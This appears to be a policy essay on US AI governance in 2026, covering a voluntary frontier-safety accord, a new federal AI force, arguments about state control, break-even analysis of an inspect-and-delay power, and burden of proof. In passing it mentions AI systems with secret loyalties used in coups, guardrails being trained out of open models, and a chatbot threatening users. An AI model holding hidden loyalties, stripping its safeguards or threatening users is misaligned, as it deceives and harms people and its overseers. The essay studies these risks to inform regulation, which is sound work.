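The agreement of 29 September has two names, and a list of safeguards that includes both counts it twice. Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he now prefers for AI, but the document is titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

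In the "Super Intelligence" safety accord, six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) promise to monitor their models for dangers such as unintended hacking. Each will have an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor to assess it, and an independent committee of its board to oversee the work. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is therefore too early to say whether the accord works.

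The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* supports the accord's approach of letting companies choose their own auditors, who don't need a government license. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. But the accord doesn't specify who decides whether controls are good enough, what penalties the government may impose, or what happens if a new company never signs.

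On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force will coordinate federal policy and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities, which gives it until around 1 February. Clayton's job includes planning responses to AI-enabled threats, according to Mint.

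The Force's other leaders include Emil Michael and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Ferguson, who would probably enforce the accord, therefore also helps run the president's AI policy, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can fire him at will.

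Without a statute, the companies kept daily control of their models, and the White House gained a say over releases. Just Security argues that such an arrangement suits both sides, because the president avoids Congress, while the leading companies help write rules that protect them from smaller rivals. That explains why companies might join a voluntary scheme, though the article appeared in June, before Altman complained about the limits on GPT-5.6.

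### Leicht's fatalism

In *Locked Down*, an essay from early August, Anton Leicht argues that the state will take control of advanced AI whatever its critics want. States have taken charge of powerful technologies from tanks to supercomputers. They failed with encryption in the 1990s because it was too hard to contain, whereas AI depends on large data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill.

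He thinks officials will keep asking questions that companies can't answer to their satisfaction. If an official asks whether someone will find a way round a model's safeguards, an honest developer can say only that it probably won't happen often. Politicians who have just seen a dangerous incident will want a stronger assurance. Officials may not need a law to gain a say in developers' decisions, because developers will give them one, partly out of fear and partly because their own models alarm them.

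Open models make the conflict sharper. Officials accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 after the company showed them how classifiers that detect dangerous requests would make the model refuse. People who download an open model can train such guardrails out of it. Leicht admits that the visible incidents so far have come from the most safety-conscious developers. He thinks this is only because others don't yet have models as capable, so his claim about open models is a forecast.

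Leicht also thinks state control could last. A government with the best AI could use it to monitor how chips are made and used, and find anyone catching up. He concludes that people should stop arguing about whether the state will have this power and try to divide it between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and third parties.

The next four months supported only part of Leicht's prediction. An intelligence chief now leads federal AI policy, which fits his expectation that control would move towards the security agencies. But after the Hugging Face breach and several more disclosures of AI hacking, the president asked companies to police themselves and dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax". Leicht could reply that the danger isn't visible enough yet, though that would make his prediction hard to disprove.

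His case for dividing the power doesn't depend on his being right about inevitability, and judged by how well power was divided, 2026 went badly. The federal government's civilian testing body, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on models, according to the Associated Press. Two former officials told the AP that the center had been asked to report informally to the White House. This makes it less useful as a separate check, though some people think it could bring the center more influence and money. The center still does technical work. In October, it issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents jointly with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA,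 CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports.

Congress could pass a statute giving that civilian body money, a protected right to publish and its own access to models, without granting it the inspect-and-delay power. Testers who depend on the companies' permission can lose their access when they find something embarrassing.

### One project or several

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers who could exploit three dangers from AI. Openly loyal AI systems would mainly help heads of state and generals, while secret loyalties would help the leaders of an AI project. Exclusive access to the strongest systems could help senior people in a company or the government.

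A legislature that thinks only about presidents or only about company leaders will miss the danger from the other. Forethought recommends that governments increase their oversight of AI projects, but also that they buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. The Pentagon's attempt to drive Anthropic out of military supply chains worked against the second recommendation, whatever its motive.

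Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, two of the paper's three authors, earlier considered a more extreme arrangement in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. They compared a single project with several competing ones in three respects.

Merging Western AI projects into one would end the race among Western developers, but its effect on China is unclear. A bigger lead might allow the West to slow down, or the merger might frighten China into going faster. The effect on security is also unclear, because a government could protect one project more heavily, but spies would try harder to break into it. The clearest difference is in the concentration of power. Several projects can expose or compete with one another, while a single project would be checked only from inside or by the rest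 of the government.

Hadshar and Davidson leaned against a single project for this reason, though they were very unsure and thought good design might matter more than the number of projects. They also denied that centralisation was inevitable, which conflicts with the more fatalistic readings of Leicht. Their comparison rests more on argument than on data, since nobody has built AGI yet.

The power to inspect and delay would leave the developers separate, which counts in its favour, but it would give one agency influence over all of them. If the agency repeatedly delayed every company except the president's favourite, the country could end up with something close to a single project that nobody had voted for.

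Refusing the state a new safety power doesn't prevent centralisation. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act already lets the president make companies accept contracts for national defence and control how scarce supplies are distributed. Read literally, the Act might let the president take so much computing power that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. She adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

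If a government project did go ahead, she would have Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. Only a statute could give a board that authority. But after *Slaughter*, the president could probably fire the board's members.

### The case for leaving the power informal

A critic can accept that the executive will interfere anyway and still think informal interference does less harm than a statute would, first because it is weaker. Just Security expects the courts to block compulsory permits quickly if no statute supports them. The limits on GPT-5.6 ended after 12 days and the export controls on Anthropic after 18, both far short of 90 days.

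Uses of informal power may also be easier to notice. Altman told the public about the government's request on the day he complied with it, and the order against Anthropic was news around the world. After a few years of delays imposed under a statute, one more might attract little attention. A new president can also drop an informal policy on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 AI order, whereas repealing a statute takes a vote in both houses of Congress.

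The argument about weakness is the most convincing, but it holds only if companies resist. A court can't quash a request that a company has already granted. OpenAI had no order to appeal, and Anthropic's models came back after negotiations, without a ruling on whether the controls were lawful. A weak power is also worse at preventing disasters, since a reckless developer can decline to join a voluntary scheme.

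The claim about visibility is subject to selection bias, because the public hears only about requests that somebody reveals. If officials asked a company to soften a model's criticism of the president and the company quietly agreed, outsiders might not know. A statute requiring the agency to publish every delay order would leave a better record, even if the orders attracted fewer headlines.

A later president can easily withdraw an informal policy, but Congress and the courts have far fewer ways to reverse it while the current president wants to keep it. The White House framework has no sunset clause like the one that forced legislators to vote on Section 702.

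Evidence about refusals would help settle this. Informal power would look weak if several companies had refused requests without suffering for it, but much like licensing if most had complied and officials had investigated or excluded the rest. Congress could ask the administration for a list of what it has requested from developers and what happened after each request. The public cases in 2026 are too few to show a pattern, and only one, the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, clearly involved punishment for refusing a demand.

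Congress could also limit the president's existing powers without granting a new one. The Center for American Progress would give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, but would require disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override whichever law he used. If Congress adopted only those limits, an export order against an AI company would have to meet the same conditions as those proposed for a safety order. The bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Until such a law is enacted, refusing the safety power would realistically leave in place roughly the arrangement that developed in 2026.

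## Comparing the two risks in one calculation without double-counting

Once a legislator knows what refusing an AI safety power would leave in place, she can compare that with granting it. She doesn't need exact figures for either danger, because she can use break-even analysis. She works out how much AI risk the power must remove to outweigh the risk of repurposing, then asks whether it could plausibly remove that much.

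Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends the method to regulators who can't quantify something important. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts one of his examples, a project with $60 million of benefits and $55 million in measurable costs. Any unmeasured harm would have to exceed $5 million to make the project a bad idea, so officials only have to judge whether it does. Sunstein noted in *Nonquantifiable* (2013) that the method works best when officials know at least an upper or lower limit on the unknown value. According to *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis* (2014), a reply to him, he suggests finding such limits from benefits that regulators have already priced, such as a saved life, then valued at about $9 million.

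### What the telephone records were worth

Mueller and Stewart (2016), in *Chasing Ghosts*, applied the method to the National Security Agency's bulk collection of American telephone records, which they had already criticised in *Secret without Reason and Costly without Accomplishment* (2014). They calculated the most that the programme could cost in a year and still be worth having:

highest worthwhile cost = successful attacks per year without any security measures × loss from each attack × share of the risk that the programme removes

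Mueller and Stewart chose inputs that favoured the agency. Its director had claimed 54 disrupted cases, of which about five might have involved the telephone records. Comparing those five with 523 terrorism-related convictions in eight years suggested a risk reduction of 1 per cent. They also assumed that telephone records were essential in a tenth of the roughly 22 per cent of terrorism cases that involved classified information, which gave 2 per cent. They then raised the figure to 4 per cent to allow for plotters whom the surveillance had deterred.

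Mueller and Stewart put the loss from an attack at $1 billion, the damage from a bomb much larger than the one that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010, and assumed one such attack a year. The programme was therefore worth at most 1 × $1 billion × 0.04 = $40 million a year. Its true cost was secret, but one large telephone company had said keeping a searchable five-year database would cost it about $50 million a year. From this, they put the cost to all the companies at over $100 million. By their estimate, the programme cost more than it was worth even before they put a price on privacy, which would add another $40 million if 40 million Americans would each pay a dollar a year to escape the programme.

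The highest worthwhile cost depends heavily on the attack:

| Loss from each attack | One attack a year | One attack every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (Boston Marathon, 2013) | $20 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion (a large bomb in Times Square) | $40 million | $2 million |
| $5 billion (London, 2005) | $200 million | $10 million |
| $200 billion (11 September 2001) | $8 billion | $400 million |
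| $5 trillion (a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station) | $200 billion | $10 billion |

Defenders of the programme objected that outsiders can't see most of its benefits. According to emptywheel's *Sucky Assessments of the Phone Dragnet*, the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees said that such programmes "do not operate in isolation", and Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, insisted that this one had helped prevent attacks. For example, a telephone record might strengthen an informant's tip even if no investigator would later credit the record with stopping a plot.

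The secrecy part of this objection is weak, because the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board read the secret files and was no more impressed. Mueller and Stewart add that some of the agency's senior managers had wanted to scrap the programme shortly before Edward Snowden exposed it, because they thought it cost more than it was worth. Indirect benefits are harder to dismiss. The Board found five cases in which the records had helped to rule out an American connection to a foreign plot, and the 4 per cent doesn't include those. But a programme that costs $100 million a year and is worth $40 million needs another $60 million a year in benefits. Over roughly seven years, each of the five cases would have to be worth about $84 million to cover that shortfall.

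The assumption that an attack would cause $1 billion in losses matters more. A $100 million programme that reduced the risk by 4 per cent would be worth having if attacks on the scale of 11 September would otherwise happen once every 80 years. Mueller and Stewart can fairly reply that nobody has shown that the programme would stop 4 per cent of such attacks. In 2001 the CIA already knew that one of the hijackers had entered the country, and the Board blamed agencies' failure to share information, not a lack of telephone records. If the programme removed only 0.1 per cent of the risk, even an attack of that size every 20 years would justify spending no more than $10 million a year.

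### Adding the harm from repurposing

Mueller and Stewart worried that officials might use the records against dissidents and journalists, and they recalled the abuses of Richard Nixon and J. Edgar Hoover, but they left this danger out of their formula. Repurposing is the main objection to an AI safety power, so it needs its own term. A legislature should grant the power if

a × L > r × H + C

On the left, *a* is how much the power lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, and *L* is the loss from one. On the right, *r* is how much the power raises the probability of repurposing, *H* is the harm from it, and *C* is the direct cost, such as inspectors' salaries and whatever people lose while waiting for a delayed model. All the figures should cover the same period, such as the power's first ten years.

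Suppose the legislature is considering the inspect-and-delay power, and the feared repurposing is a lasting dictatorship that would be as bad as an AI catastrophe. If each loss is scored at 100, each percentage point of probability is worth one point. Suppose also that the power lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, raises the probability of dictatorship by 0.2 percentage points, and has a direct cost worth 0.05 points. The expected benefit is 0.5 points and the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 points, so the legislature should grant the power, with a margin of 0.25 points.

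These inputs are invented, but they show how wrong each estimate could be before the answer changed:

| Input | Starting value | Break-even value if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, catastrophe probability removed | 0.5 percentage points | 0.25 percentage points |
| *L*, loss from the catastrophe | 100 | 50 |
| *r*, repurposing probability added | 0.2 percentage points | 0.45 percentage points |
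| *H*, harm from repurposing | 100 | 225 |
| *C*, direct cost | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Smaller errors can change the answer if they occur together. If *a* and *r* are both really 0.4, the right side is 0.45 and the legislature should refuse the power, although neither error would have been enough alone.

The probability and the harm must also describe the same event. Most documented repurposing falls far short of dictatorship. Suppose the power raises the chance of at least one politically motivated order by 50 percentage points, and the harm from such abuse is 0.4, a 250th of the loss from the catastrophe. This adds another 0.2 to the right side. Multiplying the 50 percentage points by the harm from a dictatorship would wrongly add 50. Limited abuse and dictatorship are both possible, so a full calculation includes both. The right side is then 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.45, and the margin shrinks to 0.05.

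Treating a dictatorship and an AI catastrophe as equally bad is also questionable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that concentrated power isn't in itself a catastrophe, and that predicting one requires explaining how the power becomes harmful and why people fail to correct it. That suggests a lower harm figure for most concentrations of power, though a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might deserve a higher one.

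### What forecasters expect

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over three rounds, the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The study's examples of a catastrophe included over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses and the global collapse of democracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used a much higher threshold, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

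Two other sources show how much people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which 22 concerned experts and sceptical forecasters discussed their differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers who took part in a 2023 survey.

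| Who made the estimate | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| The same experts | Catastrophe from the centralisation of power | 2030 | 18% |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if rapidly |
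| The same panel's median expert | Two more large democracies become authoritarian | 2040 | About 25% if AI progresses rapidly |
| AI researchers in 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Participants in the 22-person project | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% among the concerned, 0.12% among the sceptics |

None of these is an estimate of an AI-enabled seizure of power. Power can become centralised without a coup, and voters can elect the people who dismantle a democracy. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with one of the researchers behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, gives a judgment of importance rather than a probability, introducing coups as a risk that "could be comparably important" to AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended.

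The answers also depend on who responds. The Harvard audience gave an average of 50.5 per cent before the event, while the researchers' average was 16.2 per cent. Part of the gap may come from different wording and two more years of AI progress, but people who attend an evening about human extinction are probably more worried about it than most.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated against real events. They also say some of their thresholds may not be equivalent, since lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their categories also overlap. If an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, the event belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so anyone who added up all 24 risks would count the same deaths more than once.

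The biggest difficulty is that these estimates cover the whole danger, while *a* is only the part the power would remove. Suppose the power would prevent 18 per cent of catastrophes, as in the earlier example where an inspection and a delay both have to succeed. A legislator who accepts the sceptics' 0.12 per cent gets an *a* of about 0.02 percentage points and should refuse the power. One who accepts the concerned experts' 20 per cent gets 3.6 percentage points and should grant it. The break-even value of 0.25 percentage points corresponds to a catastrophe probability of about 1.4 per cent, which lies between those estimates.

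The choice of period can have the same effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe, if AI progresses rapidly, at 1 per cent by 2030 and 5 per cent by 2050. These forecasts give values for *a* of 0.18 and 0.9, which are on either side of break-even if nothing else changes. But a longer period also gives officials more time to abuse the power, so *r* must rise too. Forecasters who expect governments to restrict dangerous models have already counted some of the benefit of those restrictions, so their estimates may understate the danger without them.

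### Counting the same thing twice

An AI-enabled coup can count on both sides of the inequality because, as Forethought warns, company executives or government officials might attempt one. Inspections might expose a plot by a company, while delays might help a president carry one out.

Suppose the power lowers the chance of a company coup by 0.15 percentage points and raises the chance of a government coup by 0.10. In the original example, the 0.15 is part of *a* and the 0.10 is part of *r*, so the margin is still 0.25. A critic might say that the power lowers the total chance of a coup by only 0.05, reduce *a* from 0.5 to 0.4, and leave the 0.10 in *r*. This counts the government coups against the power twice, and the margin falls to 0.15. A supporter might make the opposite mistake by removing the 0.10 from *r* because coups already appear under *a*, which raises the margin to 0.35. Legislators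 can avoid both errors by listing coups separately according to who would carry them out.

Another error is to count harm that would happen without the power. Suppose officials have a 0.6 per cent chance of establishing a dictatorship with the laws they already have, and a 0.8 per cent chance if they also have the inspect-and-delay power. The correct value of *r* is the difference, 0.2. If a critic enters the full 0.8, the right side rises to 0.85, and the power appears to do more harm than good. Supporters make the same mistake if they credit inspectors with preventing catastrophes that developers would have prevented themselves.

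Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, avoided this error when they assessed the extra $75 billion a year the United States spent on domestic counterterrorism after 2001. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public would have removed 45 per cent of the risk anyway, and credited the new spending with another 50 per cent. On those assumptions, the spending was worth it only if there would otherwise have been at least 300 attacks a year as costly as the Boston bombing. Crediting the new spending with the whole 95 per cent would have lowered that figure to about 158.

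The same article shows that a cost can fit in more than one category. Analysts could count the wars that followed 11 September as part of the loss from the attacks or as a cost of counterterrorism, and Mueller and Stewart left them out of their basic calculation. A crackdown after an AI attack raises the same problem. If the government would impose it only because the attack happened, it belongs in *L*, and helping to prevent it counts as a benefit of the power. An analyst who also enters it under *H* counts the same crackdown twice, as a harm the power helps to prevent and as a harm it causes.

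An analyst can easily count intrusion twice on the same side. When an inspector lawfully reads a company's confidential files, the company's loss of privacy belongs in *C*. If the inspector then passes the files to the president's campaign, the additional harm belongs in *H*. Suppose lawful intrusion accounts for 0.02 of the direct cost in the example. An analyst who also treats every inspection as a small act of repurposing raises the right side from 0.25 to 0.27. That makes little difference here, but the same error can change the decision when privacy loss is a large part of *C*. For example, a surveillance programme that provides $200 million in benefits, costs $100 million to run and does $60 million of damage to privacy is worth having, because its total cost is $160 million. Counting the privacy damage twice raises the apparent total to $220 million, which is more than the benefits.

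The usual error with safeguards is to combine the advantages of two versions of the power. Suppose requiring a judge to approve each delay halves *r* to 0.1 but raises the direct cost to 0.06. A supporter may use this lower *r* but keep the *a* of 0.5 from the version without a judge, so the margin appears to be 0.34. But some dangerous models may get out while officials wait for a hearing or because the judge wrongly refuses an order. If this reduces *a* to 0.3, the true margin is 0.14, which is worse than the 0.25 without a judge. The safeguard is worth adding only if *a* stays above 0.41. A fast hearing might achieve that. An emergency exception might too, but officials could abuse it, so *r* would have to rise again.

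A critic can count a single scandal twice on the same side of the calculation. In the earlier examples, a base rate of 25 per cent for powers to stop dangerous products rose to 50 per cent after adjustment for the likely holder's record in 2026. Suppose a critic first adds the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic to the product cases. With one misuse in three cases, Laplace's rule gives 40 per cent. If he then makes the same adjustment for the holder's record, he gets 67 per cent, because the same events have raised his estimate twice. If all of this risk is additional to the risk under existing laws, multiplying each estimate by a harm of 0.4 gives a repurposing term of about 0.27 instead of 0.2.

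The Hugging Face breach can distort *a* in the same way. Forecasters who answered in May and June 2026 didn't know about it, so a legislator might reasonably raise their estimates a little. But she shouldn't do the same to a forecast from September, because those forecasters had probably already accounted for the breach.

### When one number decides everything

Even a calculation that counts everything once can depend entirely on the size of the worst outcome. A $100 million programme that reduces the risk of a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Station by Mueller and Stewart's 4 per cent is worthwhile if the explosion would otherwise happen once in 2,000 years. No record of terrorist attacks is long enough to rule out that rate, though Mueller and Stewart think such an attack is very unlikely.

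AI makes this problem worse. Suppose a supporter counts everyone who would never be born after human extinction and raises *L* from 100 to 100,000, while leaving the right side at 0.25. The power is then worth granting if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in 400,000. No test of inspectors could detect such a small effect. A critic can likewise raise the right side by imagining a dictatorship that lasts thousands of years, and the answer then depends on who has imagined the larger disaster.

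Readers of the security writer Schneier (2014) had a version of this argument about the telephone records. One wrote that preventing a single attack on the scale of 11 September would justify any cost. Another replied that if the United States spent its whole economic output, about $16 trillion a year, to save 10,000 lives, each life would cost $1.6 billion and people would have nothing to eat. The reply shows that a finite number of deaths can't justify unlimited spending. It is a weaker argument when the risk is extinction, because the possible loss may include the economy and everyone in it.

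Mueller and Stewart recommend that officials be roughly risk-neutral, which means judging a gamble by its average result. That discourages spending out of fear on measures that save few lives, but it doesn't solve the problem of enormous losses, because even a tiny chance of one can make the average loss very large. A legislator can at least do the calculation twice, once with extinction and permanent dictatorship included and once without them. If the answer changes, she knows it depends on probabilities nobody has measured.

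Some people object to putting harm to rights on this scale at all. Sunstein's method allows for considerations such as dignity without assigning them a numerical value. In the original example, the margin of 0.25 is one four-hundredth of the loss from the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the margin is equivalent to 2,500 deaths, and the legislator has to decide whether any harm to rights she has left out is worse than that.

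Jeremy Waldron would probably reject that question for some rights, since he thinks people shouldn't weigh them against other goods. Someone who agrees can remove every version of the power that violates such a right, then use the inequality to compare the rest. Legality is also a separate question. *Data Collection Lessons of Cost Benefit Analysis Skepticism and Legal Transparency* argues that officials can stop collecting information because it isn't worth the intrusion, whether or not the collection is constitutional. Conversely, officials with an excellent safety record could still have no right to delay a model because it criticised the president.

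## Who must prove what, and how strongly

A legislator can compare the two risks carefully and still be unsure whether the inspect-and-delay power would do more good than harm. She then needs two rules. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence isn't good enough. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win. In an ordinary civil trial, the claimant has the burden but only has to show that her account is more likely than not. A prosecutor also has the burden but must meet a much higher standard. People who say that the state must prove its case for an AI safety power often leave out the standard, which can matter more. For example, a government that only has to show a 20 per cent chance of net benefit has the burden of proof but a low standard to meet.

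### A threshold from the costs of error

Let *p* be the probability that the power does net good, *G* the cost of wrongly granting it and *R* the cost of wrongly refusing it. Granting has an expected error cost of (1 − *p*) × *G*, and refusing has one of *p* × *R*. Granting is therefore better when *p* × *R* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *G*, which rearranges to

p > G ÷ (G + R)

If a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong grant, a legislator should grant the power when its chance of doing net good is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If a wrong grant is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80 per cent. A legislator who thinks the chance is even should grant the power in the first case and refuse it in the second.

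The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to criminal trials in the 1960s. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, jurors should convict only when they are at least 91 per cent sure. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) applies the same reasoning to detaining people for crimes they might commit. This case is closer to AI safety because both involve the state using coercion to prevent a harm that hasn't happened.

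*G* and *R* measure how much worse each mistake is than the right decision would have been. Suppose correctly refusing the power scores 0, refusing it when it was needed scores −5, and granting it scores −1 either way because of the inspections and delays. *R* is then 4, the difference between −1 and −5. Using the raw score of 5 instead would give a threshold of 17 per cent rather than 20. The difference can be much larger. Jellema reports that scholars who all accept the ten-to-one ratio for criminal trials have reached standards anywhere from 55 to 95 per cent, because they value correct verdicts differently.

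People also disagree widely about the ratio itself. In one study he cites, researchers asked former psychiatric patients and doctors about physical restraints in hospitals. The median patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, which implies a threshold of 99 per cent. The median doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints, which implies 12.5 per cent. A developer who has been under an export order and an official who would be blamed for an attack may disagree just as much.

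Jellema suggests calculating the threshold that one's estimates imply, asking whether it is reasonable, and revising the estimates if it isn't. His first attempt would have allowed the state to detain a repeat offender for up to two years on a 10 per cent chance of violence. He thought that threshold was far too low, reconsidered the harms and arrived at about 50 per cent. The method makes assumptions visible, although someone who wants a particular answer can keep revising until she gets it.

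The threshold should also depend on the power. The ratios below are invented, but the order seems reasonable:

| Power | Cost of a wrong refusal, compared with a wrong grant | Chance of net good needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | 9 times | 10% |
| Inspections | 4 times | 20% |
| 90-day delays for rich developers | Equal | 50% |
| 90-day delays for small laboratories | A quarter | 80% |

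A temporary grant lowers the threshold because legislators can correct a mistake sooner. If it halves the harm from wrongly allowing delays for rich developers, the threshold falls from 50 to 33 per cent.

Some American courts also set how confident a judge must be in the probability, by requiring proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" that a person is "likely" to be dangerous. On one reading, the judge must be 90 per cent confident that the risk is at least 50 per cent. For one assessment tool, meeting that standard required a predicted risk of at least 65 per cent. Alexy's rule that more serious interferences with rights need more certain premises has a similar effect.

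This extra standard helps whichever side doesn't have the burden of proof. An uncertain probability may be too low as well as too high, and estimates of AI catastrophe vary so much that hardly any power could meet the standard. A legislature also counts the fear of abuse twice if it includes abuse in *G* and then demands extra confidence because abuse would be terrible.

### State, critics or developers

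The usual argument for putting the burden of proof on the state is that it coerces people. Inspectors enter a company whether or not it agrees. In a free country people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so whoever wants a new prohibition has to justify it. Officials also control the records of how they have used similar powers, so it would be unfair to make critics prove abuse from files that the FBI won't release.

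These are good reasons, but they apply less well to AI than to ordinary policing. Refusing to pass a statute doesn't leave developers free if the White House already influences their releases. Developers, rather than the state, also hold most of the secrets about what their models can do.

People who would put the burden of proof on critics of the power point out that repurposing often requires a long chain of events. Dean Ball's story of the idle regulator has about five steps, and if each has a 70 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole story has a 17 per cent chance. However, there are many routes to abuse. With four independent stories, each as likely as this one, the chance that at least one comes true is 52 per cent. And some routes take very few steps, such as a president ordering a loyal agency head to delay a critic's model. Supporters of the power also rely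 on a chain of events, since an inspection prevents a catastrophe only if several later steps succeed. It is fair to ask critics to explain how the abuse would happen, but not to prove that it will.

A third option is to put the burden of proof on developers, who create the hazard and hold the data. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this logic in several proposals, all of which assume that companies know more about their models than regulators do. Developers could meet the burden with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), six British industries already use them. An AI developer might argue that its model couldn't cause a catastrophe, or that its controls would prevent one.

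The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so that nobody has to prove negligence. It argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see". Ramakrishnan (2026) replies that liability after the event is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society relies so much on developers to discover the risks. He wants government or neutral experts to check developers' work beforehand.

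In the forum discussion *Reframing the burden of proof*, one commenter preferred the term "burden of evidence" because a company can report that its testers found no problems but can't prove that none exist. Another worried that very strict rules would hold back responsible developers and let less responsible ones go first.

A developer's safety case can show that a model is safe, but not that officials won't abuse the power to delay it. Requiring the developer to prove that there is no catastrophic risk may even make abuse easier. An official with a grudge could delay the model just by saying he isn't satisfied, whereas he would have to invent a risk if the agency had to find one.

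A safer rule would require developers to hand over their evidence and the agency to justify its order. If a company withheld test results that only it had, a judge could assume they were bad, much as the European Court of Human Rights drew inferences when Georgia failed to produce evidence. The American AI Security Act's deadline also leaves the final burden with the state, since a company could release its model if the government didn't finish its review in time.

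### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may adopt rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The evidence is fairly good for AI-generated media and cybersecurity. For dangers that depend on future models, it consists of laboratory studies, modelling and theory. The report uses evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the later Hugging Face breach.

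The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described two ways of easing the dilemma. Some schemes apply stricter measures when new evidence of danger appears, and others require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

The dilemma was already a political argument in 2024, during the fight over California's SB 1047. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noticed a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy", many from people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

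Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such demands for evidence can be a way to delay regulation, as they were for tobacco and fossil-fuel companies. They also think the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Past records also contain no warning of unprecedented disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had flown successfully nine times before it exploded.

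Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. Thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. Their paper lists 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments and incident reports.

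The comparison with tobacco is limited because cigarette companies disputed strong evidence that smoking kills, whereas much of the evidence about AI catastrophe doesn't exist yet. Casper and colleagues also criticise five of the 17 researchers for not disclosing ties to companies. That criticism is a reason to check the researchers' argument, but doesn't refute it. The distinction between the two kinds of rule is more useful. Later in 2025, Bommasani and a larger group recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model. On this view, thin evidence is a much stronger objection to delaying a model than to inspecting it.

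Casper and colleagues are less convincing about overreach. They argue that process rules would lead to stronger ones only if the information they produced persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society shouldn't be protected from information. This is a good answer to the fear that legislators will openly extend a power, but it doesn't address the fear of repurposing, in which officials use the same information for something else. Ball's regulator also started with paperwork, yet Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible because they count only the unnecessary paperwork.

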